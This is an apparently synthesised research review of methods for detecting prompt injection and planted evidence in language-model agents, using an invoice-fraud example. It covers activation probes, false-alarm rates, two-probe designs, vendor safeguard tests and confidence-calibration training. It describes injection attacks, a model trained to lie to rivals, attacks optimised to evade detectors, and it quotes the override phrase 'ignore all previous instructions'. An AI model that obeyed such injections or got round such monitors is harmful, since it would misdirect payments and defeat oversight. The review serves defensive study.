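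Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, had a language model rewrite the passages that accompanied questions so that the passages supported plausible wrong answers. They then measured three models' uncertainty from the logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Uncertainty stayed low or fell on questions that a model had usually answered correctly without a passage but usually got wrong with the false one. The prompt told the models to answer only from the supplied sources, which may have contributed to their certainty.

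The same researchers built correctness probes, and in nine combinations of model and question set, the best probe beat the best token-based measure by 0.01 to 0.15 in AUROC. But they tested the probes on questions without misleading passages, so the improvement does not show that a probe would detect when planted evidence had misled the model.

Context can reverse the scores of a probe trained to detect truth. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to basic yes-or-no questions. A prompt declaring "opposite day" reversed the probe's scores, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data. They then gave the model scripted conversations, including one in which it appeared to preach the spiritual power of chakras and call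 itself a god. The retrained probe still scored answers to basic science questions mostly correctly, but it scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones.

Science-fiction stories changed the scores much less than conversations in which the model seemed to have taken a position. The scores shifted more in larger Gemma models than in the smallest one. A fraudster who sends an email cannot write the assistant's side of a conversation, and Lampinen and colleagues did not test planted documents. Their result still shows that a truth probe can move in the same direction as a model's false answers on the manipulated subject.

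When a probe's scores are reversed, the model's activations may still contain information about the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which a model received a secret bit, 0 or 1, and had to report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can learn to track either one. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals, which means it ranked the bits almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the expected answer would. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

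A correctness probe trained only on honest documents could likewise be detecting either the right answer or the answer that the documents support, because the two usually coincide. Training it on misleading documents as well would separate them. That may help with facts the model learned earlier, but there is less information to draw on in the invoice case. Jayabahu's prompts stated the secret bit outright, whereas a mailbox may contain nothing that shows which bank account is genuine.

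The most direct attack on correctness probes targets models that answer questions about images. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) made small changes to images that altered the model's internal confidence but not its answer. Nearly every signal they tested, including correctness probes, then ranked wrong answers above right ones. Galil and El-Yaniv had done something similar to image classifiers. When probes were trained to resist the attack, those that became more robust also became less informative about ordinary errors. The attackers had full access to the model and could adjust every pixel, unlike someone who sends an email to an assistant. Taking confidence from a separate model helped only when the attacker had no access to that model.

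## What the probes respond to, and what false alarms cost in use

The probes that Dong and colleagues trained on AI agents had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on kinds of attack and task absent from training. The clean inputs came from other moments in attacked runs, either before the agent had opened the item containing the injection or afterwards, when it was reading something harmless. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, asked how well a detector could tell such clean inputs from injected ones without using the model.

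### High scores without the model

Kale and Vishwanath fitted a simple classifier to seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the numbers of messages and tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

Across six open-weight models, this classifier had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Probes with full access to the models' activations scored 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone gave AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.86.

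These cues come from the design of AgentDojo, the simulator in both studies. Its injections appear at predictable moments and usually make a tool output longer. If the agent always opens the bill containing the hidden instruction at its second step, a detector that flags the second step of every task would do well in the simulator but be useless on a real mailbox. Testing on new tasks doesn't expose the problem if the same cue predicts attacks in those tasks too.

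In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (June 2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang had raised a similar concern about an agent that reads screenshots. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and placed injections in a banner drawn over the screenshot, in the page's underlying text, or in a tool's output. A probe separated screens with malicious banners from clean screens at an AUROC of 0.998.

The researchers then drew other banners in the same place, with the same font and colours. One contained gibberish as long as the malicious text. The probe's score for telling gibberish banners from clean screens was statistically compatible with its score for telling malicious banners from clean screens. When they compared malicious banners directly with gibberish, the confidence interval for the AUROC included 0.5, which is chance level. The probe may therefore have detected mainly that a banner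 was present. But the test set had only 20 recordings, so it could still have responded partly to what the banners said.

For injections in text, Li and colleagues' baseline of four numbers scored 1.000, while the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. The baseline was guaranteed a perfect score because one of its numbers was how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. That difference is zero for every clean input and positive for every injected one, but a real monitor has no clean version to compare with. On banners, which add almost no text to the prompt, the baseline scored 0.614, so it does not explain the probe's 0.998. Kale and Vishwanath's baseline of seven numbers is the fairer test because it needs no clean version.

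Dong and colleagues responded to this study in a paper of their own. They found that the gap between a probe's AUROC on its training data and its AUROC on their strictest test narrowed as the training set grew. They interpret this as the probe relying less on shortcuts specific to its training data, and suggest that 80 recordings were too few. This is a good explanation for cues that differ between training and test, such as the wording of an attack. It doesn't address position and length, because a probe that relied on cues present in both sets would also have a narrow gap.

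### Clean twins and look-alikes

To test whether probes use these shortcuts, Kale and Vishwanath built cases in which position and formatting no longer indicate the answer. They took moments when an agent had just read an injection and changed only the text at that spot. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file.

| Test case | What the agent finds in the bill file | Should a probe flag it? |
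| --- | --- | --- |
| Real attack | A formatted block, signed with the user's name, that orders a transfer to the attacker | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The same order without the formatting | Yes |
| Clean twin | The ordinary bill | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The formatted block, but with a notice that a planning meeting has moved | No |
| Harmless instruction | A sentence for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

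Each attacked prompt's clean twin comes from a run of the same task without an attack. In a check on four models, 85% to 89% of attacked prompts matched their clean twins token for token except for the injection.

Kale and Vishwanath first tested probes trained by Dong and colleagues' method. In familiar applications, these probes ranked real attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87. The seven-number classifier scored 0.65 to 0.75 on the same comparison, so the probes had learned something about the injection itself. But AUROC measures only ranking. At the default probability threshold of 0.5, the probes also flagged 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes.

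Dong and colleagues' defence used a probe, also at a threshold of 0.5, to trigger a reminder about injections. Kale and Vishwanath's version of the probe flagged about a quarter of ordinary tool outputs on Qwen3-8B, so the reminder may have appeared often in runs without an attack. The completion rates suggest, however, that it did little harm in those runs.

### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as matched negatives, along with the other moments from clean runs. They also added plain-text attacks as positive examples, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table gives medians over the six models, and its percentages are the shares flagged at the default threshold.

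| Measure | Familiar applications: standard probe | Familiar applications: matched negatives | New applications: standard probe | New applications: matched negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
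| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The new probes also used a different training procedure, but this accounts for only part of the improvement. Probes trained with that procedure on the old data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

Training probes on one kind of matched negative mostly reduced false alarms on that kind. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins to the training data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Adding look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the resulting probes still flagged 37% of clean twins.

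The improvement was partly tied to one format, because all the look-alikes in training used the same signed block. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices in two other attack formats, such as after "TODO:", the new probes flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on the old data. AgentDojo also reuses one attacker account in each application, so a probe could have learned to recognise the account number.

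### Weaker detection in new applications

Kale and Vishwanath trained new probes on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested them on the other two. False alarms stayed low, but these probes missed many more attacks, including 42% of the plain-text ones. This was partly because their scores were generally lower in the unfamiliar applications, which made the fixed threshold of 0.5 too strict. The next table removes that effect by setting each threshold to flag 5% of clean twins.

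| Model | Attacks caught: standard probe | Attacks caught: matched negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 31% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 59% | 54% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 62% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30% | 82% |

The matched negatives helped a great deal on two models, made little or no difference on three, and left detection poor on Qwen3.5-9B. Training on a third application changed the AUROC against clean twins by at most 0.04.

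Many of the missed attacks would have failed anyway. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, followed 8% of the injections its probe missed and 49% of those it caught. But gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B followed missed and caught injections about equally often.

The choice of threshold can reverse the comparison between probes. Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary tool outputs in the training applications. In new applications, the probes with matched negatives then caught a median of 82% of successful attacks, against 80% for standard probes. When the threshold instead flagged 1% of ordinary outputs in the new application itself, the standard probes caught 87% and the probes with matched negatives caught 74%. A threshold that strict is above the scores of most clean twins, so it prevents most of the standard probe's false alarms on them. A company with plenty of ordinary traffic to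 measure could therefore gain less from matched negatives than the false-alarm figures suggest.

A text-only filter also did well in familiar applications. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output. With matched negatives, it separated attacks from clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99 and flagged 4% of look-alikes. But in new applications, with a threshold set on the training applications, it caught 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the probe. The main advantage of using activations was that the threshold carried over better to new applications.

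None of these tests covers the fraudster's simple notice of a change of bank. That notice falls outside Kale and Vishwanath's definition of an injection because it contains no request for the agent to do anything beyond what the user asked.

### Five methods on successful and failed attacks

Even a probe without any shortcuts detects only what its labels describe, which for most injection probes is exposure rather than compromise. Gupta and Tembey tested how five methods of reading a model's internal state behave when an attack succeeds and when it fails:

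- PIShield applies a linear probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt. Its training labels are "clean" and "injected".
- Attention Tracker selects attention heads that turn away from the trusted instruction during an attack, and its score rises as their attention to that instruction falls.
- The Role Confusion method trains probes to recognise whether the model represents text as a system instruction, a user's message, its own reasoning or a tool's output. Gupta and Tembey measured how much the outside text resembled a system instruction.
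- Dong and colleagues' exposure probe reads activations just before the model starts to write.
- J-Lens translates intermediate activations into words that the model could later use. A probe then looks for concepts related to attacks. This version also used activations from the response, so it could not block an attack before the model began to write.

They ran adapted versions of all five on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model. Qwen followed 800 of the attacks and Gemma 569. The table gives AUROCs.

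| Method | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was best at detecting successful attacks on both models, and PIShield was best at detecting failed ones. Gupta and Tembey attribute this to obvious injections being easy for a model both to recognise and to reject. An email that tells the assistant to ignore all previous instructions may produce a strong signal of an attack but do no harm, while a subtler instruction may be harder to recognise but have more influence. To follow either instruction, the model has to draw on the text that contains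 it, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that.

A detector that can tell when an attack is present may therefore be poor at telling whether it succeeded. On Gemma, J-Lens ranked successful attacks above harmless prompts barely more often than chance. A company that treated a low J-Lens score as evidence that its assistant was safe would miss many successful attacks.

Role probes have also predicted the success of attacks in other tests. Gupta and Tembey cite a study in which attackers wrote text in the style of a model's own reasoning. These forgeries succeeded 9% of the time when the model represented them least like reasoning, and 90% of the time when it represented them most like reasoning. A fraudster's forged note about a phone call would be an attack of this type.

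The comparison has some weaknesses. To get more successful attacks, the researchers rewrote some failed ones, adding a directive that presented the embedded instruction as authoritative. These rewritten attacks made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a method could have responded to the added wording. But they made up only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, and each method did better on the same group of attacks for both models. The methods were also used outside their original settings. The exposure probe's AUROC over all attacks was 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma, well below its scores in AgentDojo.

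### Predicting which attacks will succeed

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained separate probes for presence and compromise. Both use the same measurement of each attention head, taken after the model has read the prompt and before it replies:

$$\rho=\frac{S_{\text{instructions}}}{S_{\text{instructions}}+S_{\text{data}}+\epsilon}$$

Here $S_{\text{instructions}}$ is the share of the head's attention on the developer's instructions, $S_{\text{data}}$ is the share on outside text, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 60% of a head's attention is on the instructions and 20% is on an email, $\rho$ is 0.75. If a hidden order changes these shares to 30% and 50%, $\rho$ falls to about 0.38.

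On six models and four tasks, such as translation and summarising, the presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000. This was an easy test, since a separate language model given only the text averaged 0.985. When Qin and colleagues used the presence score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was only 0.707, while a probe trained on attack outcomes reached 0.953. Dong and colleagues' probes of that kind reached only 0.825 to 0.891, perhaps because their agents had many steps left in which to obey or resist, whereas the six models wrote only one reply.

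The two probes also relied on largely different attention heads. For Qwen3-8B, the presence probe typically used about 10 heads and the compromise probe 100 to 300. This supports the view that detecting an injection and following it are different processes inside a model.

The two-probe system rejects an input only if the presence probe detects an injection and the compromise probe predicts that the model will follow it. In a test where Qwen3-8B judged the sentiment of texts under the most basic instructions, 322 of 500 attacks failed without any defence. Existing detectors rejected 89% to 100% of these failed attacks. The two-probe system rejected 12%, and the successful attacks that it let through made up 1.6% of the total. Under the most protective instructions, every attack failed. The two-probe system rejected none of them, while the existing detectors rejected at least 91%.

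Suppose the assistant in the invoice case would ignore a hidden order and correctly name the old account. A detector that blocks every injection would leave the employee without an answer, and anyone could stop the company from processing a genuine invoice by hiding an order in the same email thread. The company might still want to know about the attempt, so it could use the presence score to report the email and the compromise score to decide whether to stop the assistant.

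Qin and colleagues also tested known-answer detection, which inserts a secret key into the prompt and checks whether the model still repeats it. This works only if an injection disrupts the model. The AUROC was 0.50 on three Qwen3 models, which kept repeating the key during attacks, and 0.98 on Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo, which attackers could easily hijack. A confidence signal could have the same limitation, because an injection that doesn't disrupt the model may not lower its confidence.

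Compromise also leaves traces in an agent's actions, which a company can record even if it uses a closed model. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a program to read logs of tool calls and mark where an injection entered, which later steps served it, and whether the agent resisted. On held-out data, it raised no alarm on any of 218 resisted attacks. It relies partly on whether an action involves someone outside the user's known contacts, which would help catch a payment to a fraudster but could also cause a false alarm about a supplier's genuine new account. The logs were synthetic, and a simple lookup based on the identities in them could classify 86% correctly.

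### What false alarms cost

A false alarm interrupts legitimate work if the detector blocks whatever it flags, but only triggers an extra check if flagged items go to a slower, more accurate detector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, describes the second arrangement, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and one that needs more examines only those the first has flagged. The paper reports that this, along with other changes, cut computing overhead by a factor of 5.4 at similar robustness, and that adding linear probes improved detection further.

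Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most inputs are clean. Suppose an agent reads a million tool outputs and 1% contain an attack. A 1% false-alarm rate on the 990,000 clean outputs produces 9,900 false alarms, and a 5% rate produces 49,500.

The AUROC does not determine how many attacks a detector catches at these rates. For illustration, suppose its scores for clean and attacked outputs follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.95:

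| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Attacks caught, of 10,000 | Share of alarms that are attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,900 | 5,000 | 34% |
| 5% | 49,500 | 7,500 | 13% |

A detector with an AUROC that sounds excellent can therefore miss half the attacks while two-thirds of its alarms are false. If only 0.1% of outputs contained an attack, about 5% of alarms would be real at the lower false-alarm rate and 1.5% at the higher one. Kale and Vishwanath note that an attack rate of 1% is close to an estimate for job applicants' résumés but higher than estimates for web pages.

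If the second check is another language model that takes one second per item, 9,900 false alarms would take under three hours of computing and 49,500 would take about 14. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 330 hours or 1,650 hours. A 5% false alarm rate is therefore tolerable in some systems with automated second checks, but few companies could have staff review that many emails.

Kale and Vishwanath estimated from their own tests how much checking the probes would require, also assuming that 1% of outputs contain an attack. At the default threshold in familiar applications, standard probes would send a median of 315,000 of every million tool outputs for a second check, which would take 88 hours at one second each. Probes with matched negatives would send 74,000, which would take 21 hours. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary outputs in the training applications, both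 kinds would send about 20,000.

That threshold became less reliable when the probes were used in new applications. The standard probes flagged 60,000 outputs per million, and those trained with matched negatives flagged 37,000. At most 10,000 of these can be attacks, so the false-alarm rate, intended to be 1%, was at least 5% for the standard probes and nearly 3% for the others. If half of all ordinary outputs contained instructions to human readers, as they might in a busy mailbox, the projected number of flagged outputs per million would rise to 202,000 for the standard probes and 94,000 for the others.

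### Monitors in use

OpenAI reports that it added activation-based classifiers to its safeguards for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. In its safety overview for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, by its own measurements.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes probes used in many of the company's products. They check tool results for injected instructions after the model receives the results and before it acts. According to Kale and Vishwanath, the company's September system card for Opus 5.5 describes the same practice.

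Anthropic tested the probes against an automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each scenario. The table covers models that reasoned before acting. It gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Setting and model | Without probes | With probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
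| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |

In coding, the probes cut successful attack attempts by about 70% on both models. In computer use, where a model operates a graphical interface, the reduction was only 28% on Opus 4.8. Opus 5 resisted attacks better without probes than Opus 4.8 did with them.

For web browsing, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios without these safeguards and in none with both. The test doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed.

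On a separate benchmark of 1,130 attacks found by human testers, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 without extra safeguards and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. At such low success rates, a perfect injection detector would mostly flag attacks that the model would have resisted anyway.

Attackers who can optimise their input against a probe can weaken it, as they can with image detectors. Anthropic's results for these safeguards include attack success rates but no false-alarm rates, so they don't show how often the probes flag a customer's ordinary email.

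## Training experiments: can confidence be taught to fall under tampering

Most of the models in the experiments so far were not specifically trained to recognise tampering. A developer adding such training would first have to choose what the model should learn to express.

Training can target the model's confidence in its answer, which should fall when tampering has made the answer less likely to be right. It can also target a separate report that the input looks tampered with, such as a percentage chance of tampering. If the model detects a hidden instruction and ignores it, only the chance of tampering should change. If it is unsure whether a forged notice is real, it might give 60% confidence in the new account and a 35% chance of tampering.

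Training for the first target requires the right answer to each question, and training for the second requires a record of which inputs somebody altered. Researchers who plant the attacks themselves have both, but a company that trains on its own mail often won't know which messages were fraudulent.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) argues that this pushes a model towards overconfidence even if it starts out well calibrated.

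Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and gives it the reward

$$R = a-(q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%.

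If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its average reward works out as

$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The remaining $p^2$ is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model also does best by giving that answer.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. With the squared penalty alone, a model could give an absurd answer at 0% confidence and lose nothing. A logarithmic penalty has this problem even when the reward for correctness is included. An answer with a 50% chance of being right scores at best $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong scores zero if given at 0% confidence.

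Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs. For each question, they removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs, then gave the model eight paragraphs in total. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six sets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions that it hadn't been trained on. The AUROCs measure how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

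| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: calibration error | Unfamiliar sets: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Model trained for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe on that model | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second model trained to judge its answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
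| Token probabilities of its answers | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Model trained with RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, slightly below the 63.0% of the model trained only for correctness. Instructing the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered far more than the instruction. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's calibration error was less than half that of correctness-only training, but Damani and colleagues acknowledge that it was still often high. The RLCR model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

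The HotpotQA result is weaker evidence that the model recognises its own errors. A model that is right 62% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by giving 62% confidence on every question, for an average squared error of 0.24. RLCR's average squared error was 0.21, and the correctness-only model's was 0.37, about what it would get by always giving 100% confidence. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from lowering confidence on every question.

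The training also included examples with missing evidence but none with deliberately false evidence. A model trained this way may learn to lower its confidence when a paragraph is missing, yet still raise it when someone adds a forged one.

### The same reward with tampered inputs

Suppose the assistant names the right account in 90% of clean mailboxes and 20% of tampered ones, and that fraudsters have tampered with a tenth of all mailboxes. Its overall accuracy is

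$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.2=0.83.$$

If a model can't tell clean mailboxes from tampered ones, it does best under RLCR's reward by always reporting 83% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning of tampering. A model that can tell them apart should report 90% on clean mailboxes and 20% on tampered ones, which lowers its average squared error from 0.141 to 0.097.

Training therefore needs tampered examples, because otherwise a drop in confidence is never rewarded. It also needs a signal inside the model that the model can use to distinguish tampered inputs from clean ones. Without that signal, training can only raise or lower confidence on all inputs alike. The probes on AI agents suggest that such a signal exists for injected instructions, but nobody has shown that one exists for a forged notice that resembles a genuine one.

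A real signal would also make mistakes. Suppose it flags 80% of tampered mailboxes and 10% of clean ones. The best confidence then depends on how common tampering is:

| Share of mailboxes tampered with | Best confidence after a flag | Best confidence without a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 28% | 77% |
| 10% | 57% | 88% |
| 1% | 85% | 90% |

Attacks are rare, so a developer might fill half the training set with them to give the model enough examples. The model would then learn to report 28% confidence in its answers after a flag. In a company where fraudsters have tampered with 1% of mailboxes, 85% of those answers would be right. The developer could correct the percentages afterwards, but would need to know the real attack rate.

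The model can also get more reward by answering accurately despite the tampering than by lowering its confidence. On a tampered mailbox, honest confidence receives an average reward of 0.04 at 20% accuracy and 0.81 at 90% accuracy. A model that learned not to be fooled by the fraud would report 90% confidence on every mailbox, clean or tampered. It would be a better assistant, but its confidence would no longer reveal tampering. A company that still wanted to know about the attempt would need the separate report.

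### The lack of a direct test

Searches for a direct attempt, in which researchers train a language model's stated confidence on injected text or planted evidence, found none. The closest match is a proposal. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest penalising a model when small edits change its output a lot but it expresses little uncertainty. Their score for an input is

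$$S-\lambda H,$$

where $S$ is the average change in the model's output probabilities under small edits that preserve meaning, $H$ is the entropy of its answer and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Training would push positive scores towards zero. With $S=0.5$, $H=0.15$ and $\lambda=1$, the score is 0.35, and the model could lower it by becoming either steadier or less certain.

The proposal has two weaknesses as a defence. Hiremath and Hiremath present the score as a bound on worst-case risk, but their proof sketch replaces the largest change under any edit with the average change. The average can be much smaller, so the bound does not follow for an attacker who picks the worst edit. The method also assumes that edits preserve meaning, but a forged notice changes it. If the assistant names the fraudster's account under every paraphrase of the mailbox, $S$ is zero and there is no penalty.

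*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and corrects its confidence afterwards. It adds misleading sentences to a prompt, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and measures how often the answer changes and how far the model's certainty moves. It then lowers the original confidence if the model is easily swayed. Across seven text-classification tasks and six models, this cut the average calibration error from 23% to 7%.

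Susceptibility to misleading text is thus a good guide to ordinary errors, but the program added its misleading sentences to otherwise ordinary inputs. If two forged emails have already led the assistant to choose the fraudster's account, it may keep that answer when the program adds a sentence naming a third account, and the correction would leave its confidence high. A sentence defending the old account might change the answer, but Jawad and Caragea did not test inputs that an attacker had already altered.

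### Image classifiers that learned to lose confidence

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained image classifiers to lose confidence when an image had been altered. Standard adversarial training instead teaches a classifier to name the right class of an altered image with high confidence.

Half the images in each training batch were clean. For the other half, a program changed every pixel by up to a fixed limit, searching for the change that made the network most confident in a wrong class. If the largest change to any pixel was a fraction $r$ of the limit, the network's target put a weight of $(1-r)^{10}$ on the right class and spread the rest evenly over all classes. With ten classes, the target confidence in the right class is 41% at a tenth of the limit and 10%, the same as a random guess, at half the limit.

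After training, the network rejected any image it classified with confidence below a threshold. The threshold was set so that the network rejected at most 1% of the clean images it classified correctly. Both networks could reject images. The table gives the percentage of accepted images that the network got wrong, counting only the most damaging attack on each image. Most of the attacks searched directly for high confidence in a wrong class.

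| Attack | House numbers: standard training | House numbers: falling confidence | CIFAR-10: standard training | CIFAR-10: falling confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in training | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Same kind, twice the limit | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limit on the overall size of the change | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| A few pixels changed freely | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
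| Border of the image only | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

Confidence also fell under several kinds of attack that were absent from training, especially on images of house numbers. The method raised the error on clean images less than standard adversarial training did. On CIFAR-10, before any images were rejected, that error was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% after standard adversarial training and 8.3% with no adversarial training. But the method failed almost completely against larger changes to CIFAR-10 images.

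Trying more attacks also helped the attacker. On images of house numbers, the model misclassified 23.6% of the images it accepted under the best single attack, and 39.1% under the full set of attacks with many restarts. Testing only one attack would have made the defence look considerably stronger than it was.

Stutz and colleagues needed to measure how much an attacker had altered an image, so that they could train the model's confidence to fall as the alteration grew. The number of swapped words could be that measure for small edits to text. It would not work for a forged notice, where changing a few digits is enough to replace the genuine account number with the fraudster's.

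Their target also departs from calibration, because the network learns to guess on an altered image even if it could still have recognised the picture. In effect, they trained the network to report tampering through its confidence score, so a user cannot tell a suspicious image from one that is hard to classify.

### A detector that learned to be distracted

The nearest equivalent for language models puts the signal in a separate model. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on known-answer detection, which misses an injection if the model still repeats the secret key. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a detection model, Mistral-7B in most tests, so that injections would more easily stop it from repeating the key. Each round of training had two steps. First, a program searched for wording that would make the detector repeat the key while a second model, standing in for the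 assistant, carried out the injected task. Then the researchers trained the detector to omit the key on those inputs and repeat it on clean ones. Like Stutz and colleagues, they trained against an attacker trying to evade the signal.

In tests on seven tasks and nine existing attacks, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injections. Known-answer detection with a standard model flagged up to 10% of clean inputs on some tasks and missed up to 21% of injections that a program had optimised.

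DataSentinel was weaker when the injected task was the same as the user's task. If a user asks whether a message is spam, for example, an attacker can try to change the verdict without setting a new task. The forged change of bank is an attack of this kind, because the employee and the fraudster both want the assistant to name an account.

Later evaluations were mixed. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a comparison of detectors for web-browsing agents, ranked DataSentinel among the best on text, with consistently few false alarms, although results varied widely between attacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested it on requests to reveal an application's hidden instructions. It caught only 38.3% of them, but it was not designed for such requests, many of which don't try to take over the task. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to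 Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) found that fine-tuned detectors of this kind did worse on unfamiliar prompts, and concluded that they overfit to known injection patterns.

The most damaging criticism concerns the design of known-answer detection. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) found a structural flaw that let informed attackers cut detection to as little as 1.5%. It also found that fine-tuning a detector to be more easily distracted makes the flaw worse. DataSentinel was trained against informed attackers, but only the kind its own search could find.

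### Models that learned to report interference

A model can also give the separate report itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report changes to their own activations. As in Lindsey's experiments with the forced word, they added a pattern for a concept, such as "London", and asked the model whether it detected an injection and, if so, of what. The training data covered 500 concepts and included clean examples and random patterns of the same size as the real ones, so that the model could not succeed by reporting every disturbance.

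The table shows how often five of the models detected new concepts. It also shows how often a different pattern, designed to produce a particular wrong answer to a factual question, succeeded.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Wrong answer produced before training | Wrong answer produced after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
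| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
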